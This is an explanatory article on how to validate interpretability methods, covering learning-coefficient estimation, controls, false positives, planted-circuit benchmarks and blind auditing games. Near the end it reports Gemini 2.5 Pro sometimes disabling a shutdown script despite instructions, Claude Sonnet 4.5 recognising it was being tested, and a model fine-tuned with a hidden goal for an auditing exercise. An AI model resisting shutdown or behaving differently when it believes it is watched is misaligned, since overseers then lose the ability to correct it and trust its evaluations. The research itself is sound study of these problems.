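A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. It can compute only linear functions, but many sets of matrices compute the same one. For example, if the network has two layers, each a single number, a and b, every pair with ab = 2 computes y = 2x. Miki Aoyagi derived an exact coefficient for these networks, and Lau and colleagues' estimates matched it closely for regression networks with up to 100 million parameters.

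That is more parameters than the language model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, so size alone does not make the estimator fail. But *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) points out that Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best solutions, and that a trained network may have reached a solution with a higher coefficient.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compares five samplers on solutions constructed so that their coefficients could be calculated. In networks with 10 million parameters, plain Langevin sampling had an average error near zero only at step sizes where many of its estimates diverged. A version that adapts the step size to each parameter was accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

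They then tried both samplers on a small language model, where they could check the estimates only for consistency. When the steps were too large, the adaptive sampler failed visibly, while the plain one could return plausible but inaccurate numbers. No existing theorem guarantees that either sampler works here, because the proofs assume that gradients grow more slowly than they actually do, even in deep linear networks.

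### The same measurement on regression and language

Hoogland and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the two kinds of model. They estimated the coefficient throughout the training of their regression transformer (about 50,000 parameters) and their language model (about 3 million). They marked a stage boundary wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in behaviour and structure within each stage.

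| Stage | Regression transformer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 0–1,000: predicts about zero, whatever the examples | Steps 0–900: predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 2 | Steps 1,000–40,000: learns from the examples in the prompt | Steps 900–6,500: starts using word order and learns common short phrases |
| 3 | Steps 40,000–126,000: gets worse on unusually large inputs as many normalisation weights go to zero | Steps 6,500–8,500: some heads learn to attend to the previous token |
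| 4 | Steps 126,000–320,000: these changes continue and spread to earlier layers | Steps 8,500–17,000: induction heads form and the model begins to learn in context |
| 5 | After step 320,000: no significant change found | After step 17,000: no significant change found |

Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Hoogland and colleagues tracked them by measuring where each head attended. To see when the model used word order, they removed its information about position, which began to hurt its predictions in the second stage. In the regression transformer, the average squared prediction fell to 0.1 around the end of the first stage, below the noise variance of 0.125.

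Training with other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression transformer, statistics based on second derivatives did not reveal clear boundaries. These results are good evidence that the coefficient detects real changes in both kinds of model, but weaker evidence that each boundary marks the change listed beside it. The researchers looked for changes after drawing the boundaries and had many measures to choose from.

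The findings transferred only in part. Both models first learned the best prediction they could make without earlier context, then learned to use that context. But the coefficient fell at different points in training. In the regression transformer it fell in stages 3 and 4, after in-context learning had appeared, and Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the vanishing normalisation weights partly caused this. In the language model it fell in stage 3, while the circuit for in-context learning was still forming, and the researchers do not know why. Someone who had inferred from the regression transformer that a falling coefficient means worse performance on unusual inputs would probably have misread the language model.

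### Models with billions of parameters

The true coefficient of a large language model is unknown, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked estimates of it independently in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. A solution with a high coefficient has a small low-loss region, so storing its weights should require more precision. They rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found the smallest number of allowed values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number increased linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98).

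The result supports the estimator, but both quantities rose steadily during training, and any two quantities that do so will be correlated. The fits also left out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

Researchers have also applied related measurements to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a chatbot's response with a single number, so it resembles the small regression models but is much larger. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimate how averages over nearby weights would change if particular training examples counted for more or less. They use these estimates to reweight the training data and retrain the model, aiming to remove biases such as a preference for long responses. A successful correction would show that the measurements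 are useful, but not that an estimated coefficient is accurate.

### A known circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared this kind of measurement with a circuit they had identified separately. Pythia-1B had to close nested brackets of four types, which requires tracking which ones are still open. The final model gave the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which the rules usually allowed at that point.

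They used interventions such as removing components to assign 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers to a five-stage circuit. The circuit encodes each bracket, updates a record of the open ones, uses the record to determine which type is needed, selects the matching closing bracket and adjusts the final prediction. Removing the directions that held the record lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of directions of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. They then measured the geometry of the loss around all 144 components at 154 checkpoints.

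### A sampler that changes the model

The estimator assumes that its draws stay near the trained solution. Ji and colleagues tested this on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints, using the standard software's settings. After 160 steps, a typical weight had moved by about three times its usual size. None of the 48 chains ended where the model's predictions were approximately preserved.

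At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient. The chains had in effect trained the model further on the small sample, which pushed the loss below its starting value. A stronger pull towards the trained weights did not solve the problem, because keeping the chains in the right region required raising γ from 100 to about 700,000. At that value, γ is so much larger than nβμ in the formula above that the draws carry almost no information about the data.

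Different settings, which gave the loss much less influence on the sampling, caused another problem. At the final checkpoint, sampling all the weights raised the average loss from 1.4 to 10.6, about the same as guessing uniformly among all tokens. If every draw is a ruined model with roughly the same loss, the estimate is roughly a constant minus the trained model's loss. Across the 154 checkpoints, the full-model estimates had a correlation of −0.99 with the trained model's loss, although this explanation worked much less well after step 2,000.

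The curves from the paired study cannot simply be the loss curves inverted, because in stages 3 and 4 of the regression transformer the coefficient fell while performance on typical inputs was still improving. These results still show why the deep linear check was not enough. If a sampler moves too far, the error is easy to detect when the correct coefficient is known, but in a language model the wrong estimate may look reasonable.

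### Mostly ordinary curvature

Ji and colleagues made small random changes to one component at a time and kept only those that preserved the model's predictions. They compared the results with the Fisher matrix, which contains the second derivatives of the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures μ in different directions, and its trace is their sum. Researchers have long used the Fisher matrix to measure how important parameters are, and influence functions rely on a similar curvature matrix.

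For small changes to the trained weights, the average loss differed by only 0.04% from the prediction based on curvature, as given by the Fisher matrix. At a setting that gave the loss more weight, effects beyond curvature made up about 0.03% of the estimated coefficient. Directions in which the loss grows like u⁴, the reason for using singular learning theory instead of curvature, hardly affected the measurement.

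Even the count of constrained directions depends on the settings. A direction with curvature μ contributes ½ × sμ/(1 + sμ) to the estimate, where s = nβ/γ. The table shows this for three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, which together have a true coefficient of 1.5.

| s | Curvature 100 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.750 |
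| 100 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 1.245 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 1.495 |

With three directions, the estimate settles once s is large enough. In Pythia-1B, it roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in s between 10,000 and a million, because there was no clear gap between constrained and unconstrained directions. The measurement therefore gave no single number to use as a component's coefficient.

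### The correlation of 0.51

Ji and colleagues then asked whether a component's geometry changes when its role does. For each component, they compared changes in the Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of removing that component. They ranked both series and controlled for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The remaining correlation had a median of 0.51 across components and was positive for 97% of them.

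This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears that the geometry tracks what each component does, because most of the signal came from changes that affected the whole model at once. Replacing each component's own removal effect with the median effect across all components still gave a correlation of 0.50, and replacing it with the effect of a randomly chosen other component gave 0.26. A component's own effect did beat the typical mismatched one in 82% of cases, so the trace also contained some information specific to individual components.

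A shared trend makes sense because a component's Fisher trace depends on its own weights, the inputs that earlier layers supply, and how strongly later layers respond to its output. When the researchers divided up the changes in the trace, the component's own weights accounted for only 21%.

Counting constrained directions gave a more specific signal but did not track the circuit's growth. The correlation was 0.47 for components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for those inside it. For example, suppose a component outputs kθ, the trained value of θ is 1, and the loss is ½k²(θ − 1)². The coefficient is ½ for any nonzero k, but setting θ to 0 raises the loss by ½k². Increasing k from 1 to 10 makes that rise in loss 100 times larger without changing the coefficient.

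The curvature of the loss when a component's whole output is scaled slightly up or down correlated much better with the effect of removal, at 0.97, and little of this came from the shared trend. The high correlation is not very surprising, because scaling an output down partly removes it.

Redundancy was a problem here, as it is in activation patching, because the eight heads in the first layer partly substitute for one another. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of removing each head separately, but had almost no relation to the effect of removing all eight together.

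### Using the measure without a known circuit

At the final checkpoint, the estimated coefficients and the removal tests ranked components in a similar order on the artificial bracket strings, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit, the correlation was 0.16. This second figure is less certain because the natural sample had only 177 scored positions, but people would most want to use the measure on natural text.

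The choice of units also mattered. Those correlations come from changing each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When Ji and colleagues used changes of the same absolute size for every weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. Lau and colleagues proved that the true coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables, so an estimate that depends this much on units must also be measuring something else.

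If no circuit is known, a change in one component's estimate is weak evidence that the component has taken on a new role, since the whole model may have changed. A change in the whole model's estimate is a better reason to investigate a period of training, provided that the draws preserve the model's predictions and the curve does more than follow the loss. Even then, the estimate can only suggest when something changed, and finding out what the model learned still takes interventions.

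## How to design a validation procedure

A method's success on a small regression model is weak evidence that it will work on a large language model, unless further tests connect the two. The procedure below starts with models whose correct explanation the researcher knows exactly and ends with unmodified language models. As the models become more realistic, the correct explanation becomes harder to check.

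| Step | What it tests | What a pass permits the researcher to claim | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the method's assumptions | Whether each assumption can be checked | Nothing yet, but the list determines the later tests | Later results will be hard to interpret |
| 2. Test on a model with an exact answer | The mathematics and the code | The method works when its assumptions hold | There is a bug or a mistake in the derivation |
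| 3. Break one assumption at a time | How the method fails, and whether anyone would notice | The method tolerates a measured amount of each problem | The method needs a repair or a narrower use |
| 4. Test on compiled or trained-in circuits | Performance on whole transformers | The method finds known mechanisms in small transformers | The method misses them, or the test model is too unnatural |
| 5. Test blind on planted behaviours | Misses and false alarms when nobody can steer the result | The method has a stated error rate for behaviours planted this way | The researcher's knowledge may have helped in earlier tests |
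| 6. Predict new behaviour of an unmodified model | Whether the explanation fits a natural model | The explanation predicts behaviour on this kind of input | The explanation is wrong or too narrow |
| 7. Compare with simple baselines on a real task | Usefulness | The method adds something that cheaper methods do not | The method isn't worth using here, even if it is correct |

Validating a claim about how a model computes its answers takes all seven steps, but some uses need fewer. For example, a company that wants a monitor for harmful requests mainly needs error rates on realistic inputs and a comparison with cheaper monitors.

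### An invented method and its assumptions

Take an invented method called StepFinder, which looks for the components of a transformer that carry an intermediate result. When a model adds 14 + 23 + 9, for example, one possible intermediate result is the running total, 37. StepFinder works as follows:

1. Choose a quantity z that the researcher can calculate for every prompt, such as the running total.
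2. For each component, fit a linear probe for z to the component's output.
3. Take pairs of prompts with different values of z, and replace the part of the component's output that lies along the probe's direction with the same part from the other prompt.
4. Divide the change in the model's output by the difference in z, and average over many pairs. This is the component's score.

StepFinder relies on five assumptions, each of which the researcher can test: z lies along a straight direction, z varies independently of whatever else the component carries, features do not interfere with each other, no other component compensates for a patch, and patches keep activations within their normal range. An assumption such as "the model has interpretable parts" would be too vague to test.

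For each assumption, the list should also include a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. To check for compensation, for example, the researcher can patch two components at once and compare the effect with the sum of their separate effects.

### Exact answers and broken assumptions

Suppose a regression model outputs A + B, where A = 3x₁ and B = 2x₂, and the two inputs are independent with equal variance. For z = x₁, the right scores are 3 for A and 0 for B. If StepFinder returned anything else, the code or the derivation would be wrong, because the model meets every assumption.

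The researcher then breaks the assumptions separately, so that the cause of each error is clear.

| Assumption broken | Change to the test | Right score | StepFinder's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8 | 0 for B | 1.6 for B |
| No interference | One component stores three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, and the output is twice its reading of x₁ | 0 for x₂ | −1 for x₂ |
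| No compensation | Component C makes up for 90% of any change to A | 3 for A | 0.3 for A |
| Correct settings | Patches are ten times too strong, and component D, which never exceeds 1, affects the output only above 5 | 0 for D | 0.5 for D |

A simple remedy for correlation is to use pairs that differ in x₁ but not in x₂. In the addition task, the running total usually changes along with the answer, so StepFinder could fail to distinguish them. The prompts 14 + 23 + 9 and 10 + 23 + 13 avoid this problem because both add up to 46 but their running totals are 37 and 33. Patching a component that carries the running total from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to 33 + 9, or 42, while patching one that carries only the final answer should leave it at 46.

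When features interfere, StepFinder measures a real effect, because raising x₂ does lower the output, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model uses x₂ to lower the output. The researcher should increase the number of features until the errors become serious, and record the limit as a value of √(k/d), the earlier estimate of interference. If StepFinder works up to 0.3, it should also work at the 0.11 estimated for a model of width 8,192, provided that the model's features are as independent as those in the test.

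Wrong settings are most dangerous when researchers can't detect them from the results, as when the sparse autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error recovered the fewest features. In StepFinder, reducing the patches from ten times too strong to five lowers D's score to 0 but leaves A's at 3. This instability is a warning sign that a researcher can look for in a language model without knowing the right scores.

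Language models probably violate several assumptions at once, so the researcher should finish by breaking them in combination.

### Controls

To interpret a score, the researcher needs to know what scores StepFinder gives when there is nothing to find. Four controls help with this:

- **Shuffled labels.** Give each prompt another prompt's value of z and repeat everything, including fitting the probes. High scores would come from the fitting procedure.
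- **Random directions.** Patch along random directions instead of the probe's. A similar effect would mean that the probe's direction is nothing special.
- **Random weights.** Run the method on an untrained copy of the model. Similar results would reflect the structure of the text or the architecture instead of anything the model learned.
- **Several seeds.** Retrain the model, and any part of the method that is itself trained, from different random starting points. A result that appears only once may be an accident of that run.

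Random directions alone can be too weak a baseline for a probe. Each attention head in GPT-2 small produces a 64-dimensional output. If that output varies mostly along one direction, a random direction captures only 1/64 of the variation on average. A probe that points along the main direction will beat nearly all the random ones, whatever quantity the researcher meant it to detect. A probe fitted to shuffled labels is a fairer comparison, because with strong regularisation it also tends to favour the main direction.

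### False positives among 144 heads

Suppose the researcher runs StepFinder on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and flags those whose scores exceed 95% of the scores from shuffled labels. If none of the heads carried the running total, about 7 would still be flagged by chance (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.9%. In a list of 20 flagged heads, about a third could therefore be false positives.

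The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. With N shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so the researcher would need at least 2,879 shuffles for any head to pass. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/144, and flags the first k heads. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the flagged heads will be false positives.

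Another option is to test the flagged heads again on new prompts. On average, only about 0.4 of the 7 false positives would pass a second time by chance. But a head that passes because z is correlated with something else will usually pass again.

Searching for backups makes the problem worse. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% threshold would produce about 515 false positives.

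### Two methods calibrated in stages

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested their method on two kinds of artificial data before using it on language models. They wanted to know whether a model represents "walk" as a verb simply by combining "walk" with "verb", or whether it adds something specific to that combination. The method averages the activations for each word in each grammatical class, then splits each average into

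overall mean + word effect + class effect + interaction.

In one dimension, suppose "walk" averages 5 as a noun and 3 as a verb, while "run" averages 2 as both. The overall mean is 3, the effect of "walk" is 1 and the effect of being a noun is 0.5, so the interaction for "walk" as a noun is 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Houghton and colleagues first put known effects directly into a set of representations, and their method recovered them almost exactly. They then trained small networks on artificial languages, in 37,800 runs. When a language contained no interaction, the method still detected one in 45% of runs with ReLU networks, against an expected false-positive rate of 5%. Without the earlier test, the method would have looked faulty. A better explanation is that ReLU networks create small interactions on their own, which linear networks cannot do. The researchers later found interactions in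 all six pretrained models they tested. They knew from the artificial languages that these interactions did not have to reflect anything irregular in the training text.

*What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a method that passed its exact tests and still misled its inventor. The method arranges tokens in a ring and has a language model repeatedly replace each one based on its neighbours. Two copies of the ring start with a single token different and use the same random numbers, so every later difference comes from that token. On a simple system with known behaviour, the method matched an independent prediction in every cell, and a control designed to produce mismatches did so.

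On language models, the method showed what looked like a sharp phase transition at a sampling temperature of about 0.44. It took four months to discover that the transition was an artifact of the method. At low temperatures, one model filled most of the ring with newlines, and adding a single start-of-text token reduced the most common token's share from 74% to 24%. The exact tests had shown that the method calculated its quantity correctly, but not that the quantity described the language model.

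Vera Zúñiga proposes varying the model and the method one at a time to tell which of them a result reflects. The spread of differences depended on neighbourhood size in the same way in 19 models, so that dependence reflected the method. The rate of spread went from negative to positive between training steps 256 and 512 of Pythia-410M, with the method unchanged, so it depended on the model. For StepFinder, this means running the same settings on several models and several settings on the same model.

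### Compiled and trained-in circuits

*Tracr* (2023) introduces a tool that turns a human-readable program into a transformer that runs it, so the researcher knows what every component does. But *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that results on these transformers may not generalise to naturally trained ones, because Tracr's transformers have no superposition and most of their weights and activations are zero.

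Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic transformers to follow known programs. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 models, including some that solve regression tasks. They assigned certain components of each transformer to steps of a program, then used activation patching as a training signal. They replaced a component's activation with one from another input, made the same replacement in the program, and penalised any difference between the two outputs.

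An earlier version of this technique patched only the assigned components, so it could miss unassigned components that affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 in one step, and the transformer adds up three components: 3x + 2, x and −x. Patching the assigned component, 3x + 2, always gives the right output, because the other two cancel. But patching x alone changes the output, when it should have no effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patched unassigned components and penalised any change in the output.

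The resulting weights were distributed much like those of ordinary trained transformers. When the researchers removed everything that a circuit-finding method had rejected, the models also responded more like ordinary ones than Tracr's did. The ground truth is not perfect, though. Unassigned components had little effect when the researchers replaced their activations with averages, but some had an effect when the researchers used zeros instead. The intended circuits may be incomplete, or setting activations to zero may be too disruptive to be a fair test.

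They compared five methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, did best, though EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. An earlier comparison on a few circuits that people had mapped by hand had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On the new models, ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), so having more known answers made it possible to tell the two methods apart.

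Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on these simple models will not give faithful results on leading language models. This is usually a fair assumption, but one of their results is an exception. Attribution patching without averaged gradients did badly, possibly because the models' unusually strict training left them with very small gradients. Ordinary language models may not have this problem, so researchers should find out why a method failed on a simple model before rejecting it.

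Suppose StepFinder misses some components in these models, and the researcher finds that those components store numbers as separate categories instead of along a line. This would confirm that the straight-direction assumption matters, and claims about StepFinder should then cover only quantities stored along a line. InterpBench cannot test every method, though. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate sparse autoencoders, because each InterpBench model performs one task and has too few features.

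### Blind tests on planted behaviours

A researcher who knows the right answer may adjust a method until the method produces it. An auditing game guards against this by having one group train a behaviour into a language model and another group try to discover it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and asked researchers who did not know the goal to find it. Such a test should also include models with nothing planted, because investigators who know there is something to find are likely to report something.

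For StepFinder, one group could train some models to compute the running total first (14 + 23 = 37) and others to add the last two numbers first (23 + 9 = 32). Another group would run StepFinder without knowing which order each model was trained to use.

If the method makes no errors in n independent trials, the highest error rate p compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

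The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. To show that StepFinder's false-positive rate is below 5%, the researcher would need to test it on 59 models that lack the running total and get no false positives, or on 93 such models and get one false positive. The models must also be independent, because copies of one design with different random seeds mostly test whether StepFinder works on that design.

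*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, July 2026) reports a smaller blind test. Its method tries to determine whether a model keeps one internal summary that several later tasks share, a separate summary for each task, a mixture of the two, or information spread across many components. The researchers trained six-layer transformers of each type and ran the method on them without revealing their types. It identified 14 of 16 correctly.

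The method wrongly found a shared summary in one of the 12 models that had none. This false positive rate of 8.3% is above the 5% tolerance, and the upper limit of its 95% interval is about 38%. Even with no false positives, the test would only have shown that the rate was below 22%, so 12 models were too few to show that the method met its tolerance.

The type of error also matters. In the blind test, the method mistook separate summaries for a shared one, and it correctly identified only two of the four models with separate summaries. When Ma and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, it favoured a shared summary, with separate summaries as the closest alternative. The blind test is therefore least reassuring about the distinction that matters most for those models.

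Their other evidence included a good control. Blocking the paths that the method had identified removed 75% of an effect, while blocking comparable paths elsewhere removed 15% of it. Comparing the 75% with zero instead of 15% would have overstated the result.

### How natural planted behaviours are

Evidence on whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones is limited. The circuits that Gupta and colleagues trained into models had realistic weights but unusual gradients, so a model can appear natural under one method and artificial under another. Ma and colleagues cite studies showing that how easily a method detects a planted mechanism depends on how researchers trained the mechanism into the model.

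Houghton and colleagues found that their networks had learned interactions nobody had planted, so a list of planted features may be incomplete, and some apparent false positives may be correct.

Researchers can plant the same behaviour in several ways, for example by fine-tuning on examples of it or on documents that describe it. They should report the method's results separately for each. If StepFinder detects a planted running total after only one kind of training, researchers should not assume it would detect one that arose naturally.

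### Predictions about an unmodified model

After these tests, the researcher should write down predictions about a natural model before collecting any data. Munigety did this for GPT-2 small, with separate hypotheses about which heads matter, what the features do and whether the results still hold after rewording.

Nanda and colleagues suggest predicting which small change to a prompt would stop an unwanted behaviour, designing prompts that should fool the model, or predicting the result of an intervention. With StepFinder, a researcher can also predict the model's answer without intervening. If a probe on the flagged components reads 36 instead of 37 for 14 + 23 + 9, the model should answer 45 instead of 46. The researcher can compare such predictions with guesses based on the model's most common type of error.

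The predictions should cover new kinds of prompts, and they should cover how features affect the output as well as when they fire. When Munigety changed the prompts, the features for particular names still fired at the right times but had much weaker effects on the output. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects (r = −0.56). A test that only checked when the features fired would have missed both problems.

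Correct predictions do not prove the proposed mechanism, since another mechanism might produce the same behaviour. The most useful predictions are those that differ between plausible mechanisms. For example, if a model calculates 14 + 23 + 9 by adding 23 and 9 first, an early mistake about 14 + 23 should not affect its answer.

### Simple baselines on a real task

A correct method may still be less useful than a simpler one. Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommend reading the model's written reasoning, prompting, probing and steering before trying anything more complicated.

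In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read its reasoning and suspected that the model was confused about whether finishing its task took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

Activations were useful in another case. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model often detected that it was being tested. Subtracting a direction associated with this awareness from its activations raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. According to Nanda and colleagues, sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple steering method. They also note that side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out. Subtracting random directions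 of the same size is a natural control.

The baseline should be a strong alternative method. Munigety estimated that a monitor built from sparse-autoencoder features would reduce the cost of errors per thousand queries from $1,000 with no monitor to $8.96. Both figures depend on assumed costs and an assumed error rate of 2%. Comparing the monitor with an ordinary linear probe would show more clearly whether the features were worth the effort.

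If a calculator catches more arithmetic mistakes in an AI assistant's invoices than StepFinder does, StepFinder has no practical value for this task, though its account of how the model adds may still be correct.

### When a result applies to other models

Passing all seven steps on one language model does not show that the result holds for another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a mechanism might be the same in two models:

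- **Functional:** it does the same job.
- **Developmental:** it appears at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** it is in a similar place, such as the middle layers.
- **Relational:** it interacts with other components in similar ways.
- **Configurational:** it has a similar geometry in the weights or activations.

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum requirement, while the other similarities make a claim more specific and can strengthen it. For example, a researcher might find a running total in two models without expecting the same attention head to carry it in both.

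To test the idea, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The heads' positions varied much more than this timing, even between runs of the same size. In larger models, these heads appeared somewhat earlier and ended up attending more strongly to the previous token.

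The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 within a model size and 0.95 between sizes. These high correlations partly reflect the fact that all the curves rise and then level off, so the curves' shared starting point is more convincing evidence. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to predictions, and all the models had similar designs and the same training data. The study therefore supports a narrow claim about when these heads appear in Pythia models.

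A claim about StepFinder should also name the models it covers and the kind of similarity it predicts. For example, "Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters contain a running total" is a functional claim that researchers can test on a model outside the original sample. Trott argues that such predictions would matter even if researchers could automatically analyse every new model, because researchers would still need a way to describe how models differ.

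### The dispute over small models

Researchers disagree about how much effort the early steps deserve. Gupta and colleagues defend using models whose mechanisms are fully known because they allow direct comparisons between methods. Hand-mapped circuits in language models may be wrong or incomplete, so if a method finds a different circuit, that circuit might be more accurate.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer to start with capable models and safety-related tasks. They exclude toy models, GPT-2 small and models with planted behaviours from the settings they consider broadly useful, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. They accept that work in these settings can be valuable but want a stronger justification for it. Their main example is sparse autoencoders. They think the field learned little about the method's usefulness while improving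 reconstruction scores, and much more once researchers tested it on practical tasks.

This is a strong argument against relying on reconstruction scores, but a weaker one against small models, since small models with planted features can also show that a dictionary is bad despite good reconstruction. Nanda and colleagues themselves name superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years across architectures, and much of its basic theory comes from toy models.

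Practical tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score well by catching only models that write "I should lie now". *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports their approach but regards misleading tasks as its main risk, because the more researchers optimise for a task, the worse it measures progress. Some commenters on the original post worried that a focus on near-term results would discourage the curiosity-driven research that leads to important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should do such research, but think it already gets more than its share of attention.

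In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team is also focusing more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main goal had been to fully understand models by breaking them into interpretable components. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Another is the need to investigate incidents of misbehaviour. These are reasons to work on large models now, but they don't show that tests on small models are uninformative.

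The Jacobian lens, one of several recent methods developed directly on language models, reads concepts from a model's middle layers by averaging how changes there affect later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens make this average noisy. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits each group separately and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In a purely linear model, a change has the same effect for every input, so the two versions would give the same result. An exact test on linear regression could therefore have caught a coding error, but not the noise that prompted the improvement.

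Natural-language autoencoders use copies of a model to describe its activations in words, so they cannot run on a regression transformer, which cannot write. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the method fails both as an explanation and as a practical tool, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. This criticism is serious for claims about mechanisms, but it goes too far in rejecting practical use, since the method has already helped with audits, where investigators can check a description in other ways. The earliest useful test of the method with a known answer would use a small language model with planted facts or goals, where researchers could count the false descriptions.
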